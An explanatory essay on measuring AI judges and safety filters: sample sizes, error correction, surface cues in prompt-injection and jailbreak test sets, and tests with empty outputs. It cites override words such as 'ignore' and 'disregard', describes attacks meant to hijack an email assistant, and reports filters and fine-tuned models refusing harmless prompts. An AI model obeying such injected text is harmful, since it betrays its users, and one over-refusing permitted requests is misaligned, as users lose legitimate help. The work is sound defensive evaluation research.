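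Asking a judge about the same case repeatedly has a similar problem, because a judge that gets a case wrong once will often get it wrong again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten verdicts on one case gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. Repetition averages out some of the randomness in a judge's verdicts, but it can't replace new cases.

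### The share of bad cases

A test for a safety filter should rarely contain bad cases in the same proportion as real traffic. If one prompt in a thousand is bad, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three bad prompts, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Finding 300 would mean labelling about 300,000. It takes much less labelling to collect bad and acceptable cases separately, choose the number of each according to the precision needed, and then calculate what the results imply at the real base rate.

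A filter's precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, depends on how common bad cases are. A filter with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity has 99% precision when half the test cases are bad. Its precision falls to 91% when one case in ten is bad, 49% when one in a hundred is, and about 9% when one in a thousand is.

When bad cases are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, and small tests measure low false-alarm rates poorly. Suppose the 99% specificity comes from one false alarm on 100 acceptable cases. The exact confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. With one bad case in a thousand, precision could be from 2% to 79%, even if the 95% sensitivity is exactly right. Thirty false alarms on 3,000 acceptable cases would narrow that range to 6–12%.

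Developers can choose the proportions by working out which error rates the test has to rule out. If they want at least half of the flags to be correct at a base rate of one in a thousand, and sensitivity is 95%, the false-alarm rate has to be below 0.095%. Showing this takes about 3,150 acceptable cases without a single false alarm. Showing that sensitivity is above 90% takes only 29 bad cases without a miss, though more are needed to give the filter a fair chance of passing. A test for this use should therefore contain many more acceptable cases than bad ones. The proportions might be reversed for a filter that guards against a catastrophic harm, if false alarms are tolerable.

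The calculation assumes that the cases in each group resemble those the evaluator will be used on. If the 3,150 acceptable prompts are all easy, the estimated false-alarm rate will be precise but too low, and its confidence interval will not reflect the error.

### Comparing two evaluators on the same cases

When a new evaluator and an old one judge the same cases, the cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the cases on which exactly one evaluator is right. If the two are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right in any such case.

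The appendix of *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a worked example with 20 cases. Two methods are both right on seven and both wrong on four. The new method alone is right on eight, and the old method alone is right on one. The new method's accuracy is 75% and the old one's is 40%, but only the nine cases where they disagree are evidence of a difference. If each method were equally likely to be the right one in each of those cases, the chance of either being right in at least eight of the nine would be 20/512. This gives a *p*-value of about 0.039, just below the conventional limit of 0.05.

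Five disagreements between an AI judge and humans can never show a difference at the 0.05 level. Even if all five point the same way, a fair coin would land the same way five times in a row with probability 1/16, or 0.0625. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared an AI judge with human listeners on altered audio clips, with at most eight clips in each comparison. Only two of its 48 comparisons reached the 0.05 level, and in both, the humans flagged all eight clips and the AI judge flagged none. In some of the others, all the disagreements pointed the same way, but there were only five. The study treats these as unconfirmed, which is right, since a test this small would miss most real differences.

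A normal approximation to McNemar's test works well when there are many disagreements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25. The choice can still matter in borderline cases. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compares two models whose scores differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The *p*-value is 0.049 with the approximate test and 0.054 with the exact test. These fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but both are too close to it for either result to deserve much weight.

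The number of cases needed depends on how often the evaluators disagree, *d*, and on the gap in accuracy, δ. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 0.05 level, it is roughly

*N* = 7.85 × (*d* − δ²) / δ².

If two filters disagree on 10% of cases, detecting a four-point difference in their accuracy takes about 480 cases, and detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,950. Kotawala found that testing both models on the same questions cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, compared with a formula for separate sets of questions. Even so, 11 of 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard had too few questions to detect the gap shown. These 11 included every gap of two points or less and none above five points.

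Clustering can also increase the number of questions needed to tell two models apart. On another leaderboard, two models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect the gap. But the gap came mainly from particular subjects. When Kotawala treated each subject as a cluster, the number needed rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark's 12,032 questions.

When comparing two safety filters, it is best to run McNemar's test separately on bad cases and acceptable ones. A filter that is merely stricter, perhaps because of a lower blocking threshold, will do better on bad cases and worse on acceptable ones. If testers pool the two groups, they can make either filter win by changing the proportion of bad cases.

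### Correcting for a judge's known errors

Developers also use judges to measure things like how often a chatbot breaks a policy. The share of responses that the judge flags generally differs from the true rate, because the judge misses some bad responses and flags some acceptable ones, but developers often report it as the true rate.

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let *p* be the true share of bad responses, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *t* its specificity. The judge flags a share *s* of the bad responses and a share 1 − *t* of the acceptable ones, so the total share it flags is

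*f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) = *p*(*s* + *t* − 1) + (1 − *t*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

If the judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and flags 20% of responses, the true rate of bad responses is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. At that rate, 250 of 2,000 responses are bad. The judge flags 225 of those and 175 of the 1,750 acceptable ones, for a total of 400, which matches the 20% flag rate.

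Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their main simulation, the judge recognized 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. It scored 1,000 answers, and they estimated its error rates from 200 separate calibration cases with human labels. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of 21 values of the true accuracy. Intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

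The corrected intervals also have to be wider, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *t* − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of responses the judge has scored, *m*₀ the number of acceptable calibration cases and *m*₁ the number of bad ones. Judging more responses shrinks only the first term. In the example above, suppose the judge scored 10,000 responses and the testers had 100 calibration cases of each kind. The raw result looks precise, at 20% ± 0.8 points. The corrected result is 12.5% ± 6.6 points, so the true rate could be 6% or 19%. With only 20 calibration cases of each kind, the interval would run from zero to about 27%.

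The formula also shows which calibration cases are most useful. When bad responses are uncommon, (1 − *p*)² is much larger than *p*², so most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. Splitting the 200 calibration cases into 175 acceptable and 25 bad would reduce the margin from 6.6 points to about 5.3. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first and using the judge's errors on them to decide how to divide the rest.

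Another method is to simulate the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of review comments as similar or not. On 164 calibration pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others. The study repeated its correction 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates at random around these figures and resampling the 82 papers under review, so the interval allowed for both sources of uncertainty and for clustering by paper. Three false alarms in 94 are consistent with a false-alarm rate from under 1% to about 9%. If few of the pairs are truly similar, this range alone could greatly change the corrected rate.

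Even these intervals leave out variation from the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) finds that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that included this variation.

### When the labels are better spent without the judge

Since the correction needs human labels, testers could instead use those labels to estimate the rate directly. In the example, testers who labelled 200 random responses would find about 25 bad ones. Their estimate would be 12.5% ± 4.6 points, which is more precise than the ±5.3 points they would get by using the same 200 labels to calibrate the judge.

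Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge improves on direct labelling. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can score unlimited responses, both have to be above about 85% for it to help. At 90%, it helps only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At 99%, it helps when the true rate is above roughly 1%. The true rate in safety work is often lower than that, so even a judge this accurate often wouldn't help. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot responses, was good enough to beat direct labelling. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

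Sometimes developers only need to show that a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the share of responses that the judge would flag, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. If the limit is 10% and the judge again has both rates at 90%, a chatbot exactly at the limit would have 18% of its responses flagged. With 100 calibration cases of each kind and 10,000 judged responses, the margin lowers the pass mark to about 13.5%. To have an even chance of passing, a chatbot would need a true failure rate of about 4.4%, less than half the limit. In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method worked better than direct human testing when the judge was accurate, but worse in some cases when the judge was poor.

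### When the correction misleads

The denominator *s* + *t* − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags bad and acceptable responses equally often. A small J magnifies any mistake in the judge's estimated error rates. If J is 0.1, overstating the false-alarm rate by one percentage point can move the corrected rate by about ten.

The other danger is using one set of calibration cases for several systems. The correction works when systems have different shares of bad responses, but it assumes the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all of them. Suppose two chatbots each give bad responses 10% of the time. The judge has 90% sensitivity for both, but its specificity is 90% for the first and 85% for the second, perhaps because it wrongly penalizes the second's writing style. It flags 18% of the first chatbot's responses and 22.5% of the second's.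 If the testers apply the first chatbot's error rates to both, the corrected rates are 10% and 15.6%, so the correction widens a false gap from 4.5 points to 5.6.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) shows how bad this can get. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked MMLU-Pro benchmark answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The benchmark has an answer key, so the models' true accuracies were known. In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen.

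| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Gemma 3 was the better model, but it scored well below the other model on the raw verdicts and even further below after the shared correction. The 95% intervals for the corrected difference excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the wrong ranking. Calibrating each model separately removed this false confidence, but the intervals were around 100 points wide, too wide to show which model was better.

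PPI++ (prediction-powered inference) did better. It starts from each model's human-labelled accuracy and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the larger set. The adjustment gets less weight when the judge is poor, so the method never divides by a small J. It put Gemma 3 ahead by 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other, which is the right direction but far too large.

A judge that looks acceptable can also give misleading results. In mathematics, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the differences in J between the models could have been due to chance. But the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, again with intervals that excluded zero. When two systems are nearly equal, even a modest difference in how the judge evaluates them can determine which one appears better.

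Fiedler advises testers to report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals, and to weaken their claims when J is low or differs between systems. Estimating these requires human labels for every system in the comparison, so testers still have to do much of the labeling that a shared calibration was meant to avoid.

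## Finding surface cues that give the answer away

A test can have thousands of independent cases and still be easy to pass without understanding any of them. If most of the bad prompts in a test contain the word "ignore" and hardly any of the acceptable ones do, a rule that flags every prompt containing "ignore" will score well. Adding more cases of the same sort will only make the estimate of its score more precise. The word is a surface cue, a feature that predicts the label in the test set without being the reason for it. Testers can find such cues by running rules that can't do the task and seeing how well they score.

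### Trivial baselines

These rules are known as trivial baselines, and each can expose a different weakness in a test.

| Baseline | What a high score reveals |
|---|---|
| The same verdict for every case | The labels are lopsided, or the metric ignores one kind of error |
| A list of suspicious words | Obvious vocabulary separates the labels |
| Length alone | Bad cases tend to be longer or shorter than acceptable ones |
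| Format alone, such as numbered steps or odd capitals | Bad and acceptable cases look different on the page |
| The response without the prompt, or the prompt without the response | Half of the case is enough to guess the label |
| A small word-count classifier | Some combination of words separates the labels, perhaps one that nobody thought of |

The word-count classifier usually starts with TF-IDF, which gives each word or pair of neighbouring words a number that rises with how often it occurs in the text and falls with how many other texts contain it. The classifier learns a weight for each word from labelled cases, adds up the weighted numbers and flags the text if the total is high enough. It almost entirely ignores word order, so it is unlikely to distinguish a request to ignore the rules from a question about why somebody ignored them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*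 (2026) treats the classifier's score as a lower bound on how much the wording alone gives away.

That bound can be high. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random bad case higher than a random acceptable one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Testers should train this baseline on some cases and score it on others, because otherwise memorization inflates its score. A common method is to split the set into five parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

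A keyword list is quicker to build than a classifier, but a low score from one is only weak evidence that a test has no surface cues. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested filters against prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. Hand-written keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in a test of 3,918 prompts, for an F1 of 0.067. On the same prompts, a classifier based on how often each word appears had an F1 of 0.966. The wording was enough to identify nearly all the attacks, but the keyword rules listed the wrong words.

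Testers should report every baseline's score beside the evaluator's and treat the best baseline as the floor. On Shire and Kim's test, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.69, and their best fine-tuned model scored 0.988. The model looks far better than the constant rule, but it beats the word-count classifier by only 0.022. If *S* is the evaluator's score and *B* the best baseline's, the share of the remaining distance that the evaluator covers is

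(*S* − *B*) / (1 − *B*),

which here is about two-thirds. Cohen's kappa makes the same correction, with chance agreement in place of the best baseline.

A high floor does not prove that the evaluator relies on surface cues. The word-count classifier learned from the test set's own labels, but a judge that has never seen the set has had no chance to learn which words predict those labels. An evaluator trained on similar data could have learned the cues, but its overall score can't be used to tell whether it did.

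### Why accuracy fails on lopsided sets

The constant rule, which gives every item the same answer, is the easiest baseline to run, and it would score almost perfectly on some published datasets. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released the submissions to a public challenge whose participants wrote emails meant to hijack an AI email assistant. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) sorted the submissions by how far each attack got. An attack fully succeeded only if it got past the defences and made the assistant send the right content to the right address. That happened in 0.814% of the 370,724 submissions in the first phase and 0.337% of the 90,916 in the second, so a rule that always answered "not a full success" would be right more than 99% of the time in each phase.

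A rule that predicts every attack will fail is therefore 99.2% accurate on the first phase and 99.7% accurate on the second, without reading any emails. This accuracy depends on the label being "successful attack". Every submission was an attack, so if the label were "attack", a rule that called every email harmless would always be wrong.

Suppose an evaluator catches half of the successful attacks in the first phase and raises false alarms on 1% of the other cases. Its accuracy is 98.6%, so it ranks below the rule that catches nothing. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks the evaluator above that rule. The evaluator scores 74.5%, and any constant rule scores exactly 50%, whatever the mix of cases.

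F1 avoids this trap, since a rule that flags nothing has zero sensitivity and scores zero. But F1 ignores acceptable cases that the evaluator rightly passes, so flagging everything scores well when most cases are bad. If a share *p* of the cases are bad, flagging everything has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Hashmi and colleagues also used BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in web pages, tables and other outside content, in a version with 175,000 attacks and 1,200 harmless cases. Flagging all of it gives an F1 of 0.997. A detector that they trained on BIPIA scored 0.738 on the test portion. That would be much worse than flagging everything at the same mix of cases, but slightly better at an even mix, where flagging everything scores 0.67.

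A low F1 can also look worse than it is. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector to predict full success on the email data and tested it on a random part of the same data. Its F1 was 0.167. Flagging everything would have scored about 0.015, so the detector had learned something, though it was too weak to use.

### Guessing the label from half of the case

The best-known demonstration of surface cues comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that used only the workers' sentences. It got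 67% of the labels right, while always choosing the most common label would get 34%. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it got about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

The cues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never". To write a sentence that the caption implied, they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", or dropped details, which also made these sentences shorter. When the sentence was supposed to be neither implied nor contradicted, they tended to add a purpose or a cause. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose worked example used "animals" and "outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" became markers of implied sentences. People who write cases for a safety test may also copy the examples they are given, so it helps to give different writers different examples.

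Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar check on ten datasets. Their model saw only the second sentence of each pair, yet on six datasets it clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%, which came from a system that could read both sentences. On the other four datasets it did no better than guessing the most common label, so a dataset can pass this check. Poliak and colleagues recommended that future reports on such datasets include this baseline.

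They also gave a simple way to search for giveaway words. For each word *w* and label *l*, testers compute

*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

the share of cases containing the word that have that label. A word that occurs in one case always scores 1, so testers should ignore rare words or add a constant to every count, as Gururangan and colleagues did.

For an evaluator that judges responses, the equivalent check is to hide the prompt, and then to hide the response instead. Suppose every unsafe response in a test answers a harmful request, and every safe response answers an innocent one. A filter that reads only the prompts can then get a perfect score. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the safe cases would prevent this. Testers can run the real evaluator with the prompt or the response hidden, but they should also train a small classifier on the part that remains. The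 evaluator may do badly only because the missing text confuses it, even if the remaining part gives the answer away.

Sometimes the response alone is enough to judge a case. Working instructions for a weapon are unsafe whatever the user asked, so a filter can correctly flag them without seeing the request. A high score on responses alone is a problem when the developers claim that the evaluator takes the conversation into account, because the test then provides no evidence for that claim.

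The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, had this problem. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could pick the true answer 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. A judge's score on that version would therefore be weak evidence of whether it can recognize truth.

### Length and format

Length is harder to interpret because it can be a real warning sign. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays and sometimes hallucinate (invent findings). A classifier given only a response's length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and two facts about the question raised this to only 0.858. Among the longest fifth of responses, 97% contained a hallucination. A longer report contains more claims and so has more chances to be wrong, and a hospital could sensibly send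 long reports for review.

A detector that scores 0.85 on these responses may have learned only that long ones are risky. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found something similar with hallucination detectors for ordinary questions. On answers from a Llama model, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.671 across three datasets, almost the same as the 0.678 of eRank, a dedicated method. The best method in the comparison reached 0.784, so not every detector was measuring only length. Testers can check whether a detector relies on length by comparing responses of similar length. On one type of X-ray question, where all the answers were short, the length rule fell to 0.449, slightly worse than guessing.

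When bad and acceptable cases come from different sources, they often differ in format, and a classifier may only be recognizing the source. The garbled spelling in the larger test by Armstrong and colleagues was a cue of this kind. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) describes a subtler example, in which a word-count detector of successful jailbreaks had mostly learned to recognize the style of instructions. It flagged text that read like a procedure, although many successful jailbreaks did not contain procedural language. An ordinary recipe would be a good harmless test case for such a detector.

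### The NotInject test

The baselines show that the data contains a cue. To find out whether a filter depends on it, testers need cases where the cue points to the wrong label. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces a set of such cases called NotInject, made up of harmless sentences containing words common in prompt injections.

They first collected a set of attacks and a set of ordinary harmless prompts, and ranked the words in each by frequency. For every word they subtracted its rank among the attacks from its rank among the harmless prompts:

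Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*_harmless(*w*) − *R*_attack(*w*).

A word that ranks 3,000th in the harmless prompts and 40th in the attacks scores 2,960, which makes it a strong candidate. GPT-4o-mini removed candidates that seemed irrelevant. Three people with security expertise then rated how often each remaining word appears in attacks, on a scale from 1 to 5, and Li and Liu kept the 113 words that averaged above 3, including "ignore". GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences with one of these words, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model checked the sentences for hidden attacks, and people reviewed them all.

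Li and Liu ran existing filters on the 339 sentences, ordinary harmless prompts, and attacks. They also tested GPT-4o as a judge and their own filter, InjecGuard. The last two rows of the table add the constant rules.

| Evaluator | NotInject sentences passed | Ordinary harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% | 41.6% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% | 43.6% |
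| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% | 44.6% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% | 74.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% | 77.2% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Flag everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Pass everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops flag nearly everything, including most ordinary harmless prompts, so their scores on NotInject are weak evidence that suspicious words in particular trigger them. ProtectAIv2 is a better example of the problem, since it passes 86% of ordinary harmless prompts but only 57% of the NotInject sentences.

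Li and Liu compare scores like that 57% with random guessing at 50%. But every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so the rule that passes everything scores 100%. LlamaGuard3 scores nearly as high while missing most attacks. The rule also averages 66.7% across the three columns, because two of them contain only harmless text. That average is higher than those of four of the eight evaluators in the table.

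ProtectAIv2 passed 76% of the sentences with one suspicious word, 48% of those with two and 46% of those with three. The groups also differ in topic. The one-word group has 58 everyday requests and 16 technical ones, while the three-word group has 19 and 41. If the filter also tends to flag technical language, some of the drop comes from that rather than from the suspicious words.

Li and Liu also describe a quick way to find the words that a particular filter wrongly associates with attacks. They ran the filter on each entry in its vocabulary separately. A single word can't be an attack, so each one the filter flags is a trigger that testers can put into harmless sentences.

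### Taking the suspicious words out

If the words cause the false alarms, removing the words should stop them. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 113 three-word sentences. The table gives the share of harmless text that each filter blocked.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts | NotInject, three words | Same sentences, words removed |
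|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues take the results as causal evidence that the filters respond to the words. This is convincing for ProtectAIv2, where removing the words eliminated three-quarters of the difference between NotInject and ordinary prompts. But for LakeraGuard it eliminated less than a quarter, and Deepset's false alarms fell by only 0.9 points, or one sentence out of 113. Something else about these sentences must be setting off those two filters, perhaps their topic or style. Deleting words may also have left some sentences ungrammatical, which could itself set off a filter.

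The results for LakeraGuard also show why testers should record the date and the filter's version. Li and Liu found in 2024 that LakeraGuard blocked about 20% of the three-word sentences, and the later study found that it blocked 58.5%. It is a commercial service, so its makers may have changed it between the studies.

A question's position in the prompt can also be a cue. Li and colleagues also put two harmless questions into one prompt and gave it to language models that had been fine-tuned to resist prompt injections. On general-knowledge questions, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. The original model refused 0.5% and 4%. In the training data for such defences, attacks often come late in the prompt, and the fine-tuned model seems to have learned to treat whatever comes second as an attack. A test with one question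 per prompt would not reveal this.

### Harmless prompts from public sources

Li and Liu warned that NotInject might not cover the variety of real harmless requests and so could understate false alarms. To test this, Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations. They selected prompts about security, instructions, system prompts and similar subjects, without looking at how any filter classified them. They also wrote 600 harmless prompts designed to resemble attacks.

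Their best fine-tuned model, which had scored 0.988 on the main test, blocked 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the written ones, but only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. Raising the threshold couldn't fix this, because the model gave high scores to the prompts it wrongly blocked. With every training seed they tried, it still blocked at least 15% of the public prompts at any threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher.

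However, the written prompts greatly overstated the problem for ProtectAI's filter, which blocked 41% of them but only 8% of the public prompts. They understated it for Llama Guard 3, which blocked 10% of the written prompts and 24% of the public ones. Since neither set can replace the other, a test should include both and report their results separately. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts for their subject matter, so even the lower figures are not estimates of the false-alarm rate on everyday traffic.

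The public prompts also helped show what the filters were reacting to. The fine-tuned model blocked 59% of those phrased like instructions, such as a request to act as some character, and 25% of the others. The word-count classifier treated words such as "tool", "system" and "disregard" as strong signs of an attack. It gave a 0.85 probability of attack to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking, though a conscientious developer might ask for this.

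### Repairing the test

When a baseline scores too well, testers can balance the cue across the labels, drop the cases that give the answer away, or add cases where the cue is misleading, though any of these changes can create a new cue.

Balancing a cue means making it equally frequent within each label, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose "ignore" appears in 90 of 100 bad prompts and 5 of 100 acceptable ones. Adding 85 acceptable prompts with the word would make the totals equal, but the word would then appear in only 49% of the 185 acceptable prompts, compared with 90% of the bad ones. Of the 105 prompts without the word, 95 would be acceptable, so its absence would still be a strong cue. Replacing 85 acceptable prompts that lack the word with 85 that contain it would work, because 90% of each group would then contain it.

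Balancing the obvious cues can also leave others in place. After TurnTrout's result, TruthfulQA's creators released a version with one true and one false answer to each question. As *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains, they chose false answers similar to the true ones in format and length where possible. *Judging by the Cover* reports that a classifier using six surface features, including negations, hedging and word count, still picks the true answer 68.9% of the time without using the question, compared with 50% for guessing.

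Dropping cases can be automated. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly trained a word-count classifier to separate them from harmless ones. Each round kept the half that the classifier separated least well, until it could no longer distinguish the two groups by word counts. This works against cues that the classifier can detect, but it also tends to keep harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful, because they resemble the harmless ones. If 2% of the original labels were wrong and all of those prompts survived, they would make up about a fifth of the 15,000 that remained. People should therefore recheck the labels after filtering as well as before.

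Gururangan and colleagues also warn that if testers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two kinds of sentence and become a cue for those instead. They preferred balancing for this reason, and because the easy cases are often good examples of the task.

Adding hard harmless cases is probably the most useful repair for a safety filter, but the new cases can have a recognizable style. Hashmi and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on two sets of attacks and harmless text, and it raised false alarms on 65.2% of the harmless prompts in NotInject. When they added part of NotInject to the training data, the rate on the rest fell to 0.6%. The classifier only adds up word weights, so it can't have learned to understand intent and must have found wording that marks these prompts as harmless. Such an improvement can be narrow. When Shire and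 Kim added 419 written harmless prompts to their best model's training data, its false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts.

Developers can also overcorrect the filter. Li and Liu trained InjecGuard with different numbers of generated harmless prompts containing its trigger words. When they increased the number from 500 to 2,000, the share of harmless NotInject prompts it let through rose from 75% to 93%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 81% to 71%. Developers who tested only on NotInject would have seen steady improvement and missed the drop in attacks caught.

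After any repair, testers should run all the baselines again. If they used a classifier to choose which cases to drop, they need a different one for this check, because the repair was designed to make the first one score badly. Instead of repairing the test, they can report the evaluator's score separately on the cases that the best baseline gets right and those it gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues did this with three language-inference systems. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the cases that the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. The remaining cases are a severe test because their cues tend to point to the wrong answer.

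## Testing the evaluator with empty and deliberately wrong outputs

Trivial baselines replace the evaluator to show how easy its test cases are. Testers can also keep the evaluator and replace the AI system's outputs with ones they know are worthless, then count how many pass. Annotators don't need to label the crudest of these outputs, because an empty reply to a request for working code is wrong under any labelling rules.

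Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give two conditions that a benchmark for AI agents has to meet. Task validity means that a system can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the evaluator passes the work if and only if the system has succeeded. Together, they require that

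has the ability ⇔ does the task ⇔ gets a pass.

A test lacks task validity if a system can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question without knowing the subject, or if a broken website makes the task impossible. It lacks outcome validity if an incorrect fix can pass a weak unit test, or if a strict evaluator rejects good work.

### Five kinds of worthless output

It makes sense to start with the crudest outputs, which are the cheapest to make.

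- An empty reply should fail any task that calls for an answer or an action.
- The same text for every task, such as a polite offer to help, should fail too. If a judge passes it, the judge is probably rewarding tone or fluency.
- A random answer in the right format will sometimes pass by luck. Testers should compare the pass rate with chance, which is 25% for questions with four options.
- The correct answer to a different question has a natural length and style, so an evaluator can't reject it for looking odd. Swapping answers between questions on the same topic makes this check harder.
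- A correct answer with one planted error is the hardest to reject, and testers can plant errors of several known types.

Submitting an empty reply takes almost no effort, so testers can try it on every task and list the tasks where it passes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends this and treats any score above zero as a flaw in the evaluation.

Safety filters are an exception because they should pass an empty response, which harms nobody. But if developers use the filter's verdicts to score a chatbot's safety, a chatbot that never replies gets a perfect score. The fault lies in the task, which a chatbot can pass without being able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Adding harmless requests that the chatbot has to answer would fix this problem.

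### The agent that did nothing

τ-bench tests AI agents as customer-service staff for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Zhu and colleagues gave it an agent that returned only empty replies. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, or 19 of the 50, while an agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35%. The 19 tasks were deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent would look up the ticket, find the rule and refuse. The evaluator counted the task as a success if the airline's records stayed the same, and doing nothing also leaves them the same.

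The GPT-4o agent may still have been more useful than the empty agent, despite its lower score. Suppose an agent passes 8 of the 19 impossible tasks and 10 of the other 31. It scores 36% overall, below the empty agent's 38%. Reporting the two groups separately distinguishes the agents, with 42% and 32% for the working agent and 100% and 0% for the empty one. The impossible tasks are worth keeping because recognizing a forbidden request is part of the job, but the evaluator needs some evidence that the agent checked the ticket and told the customer.

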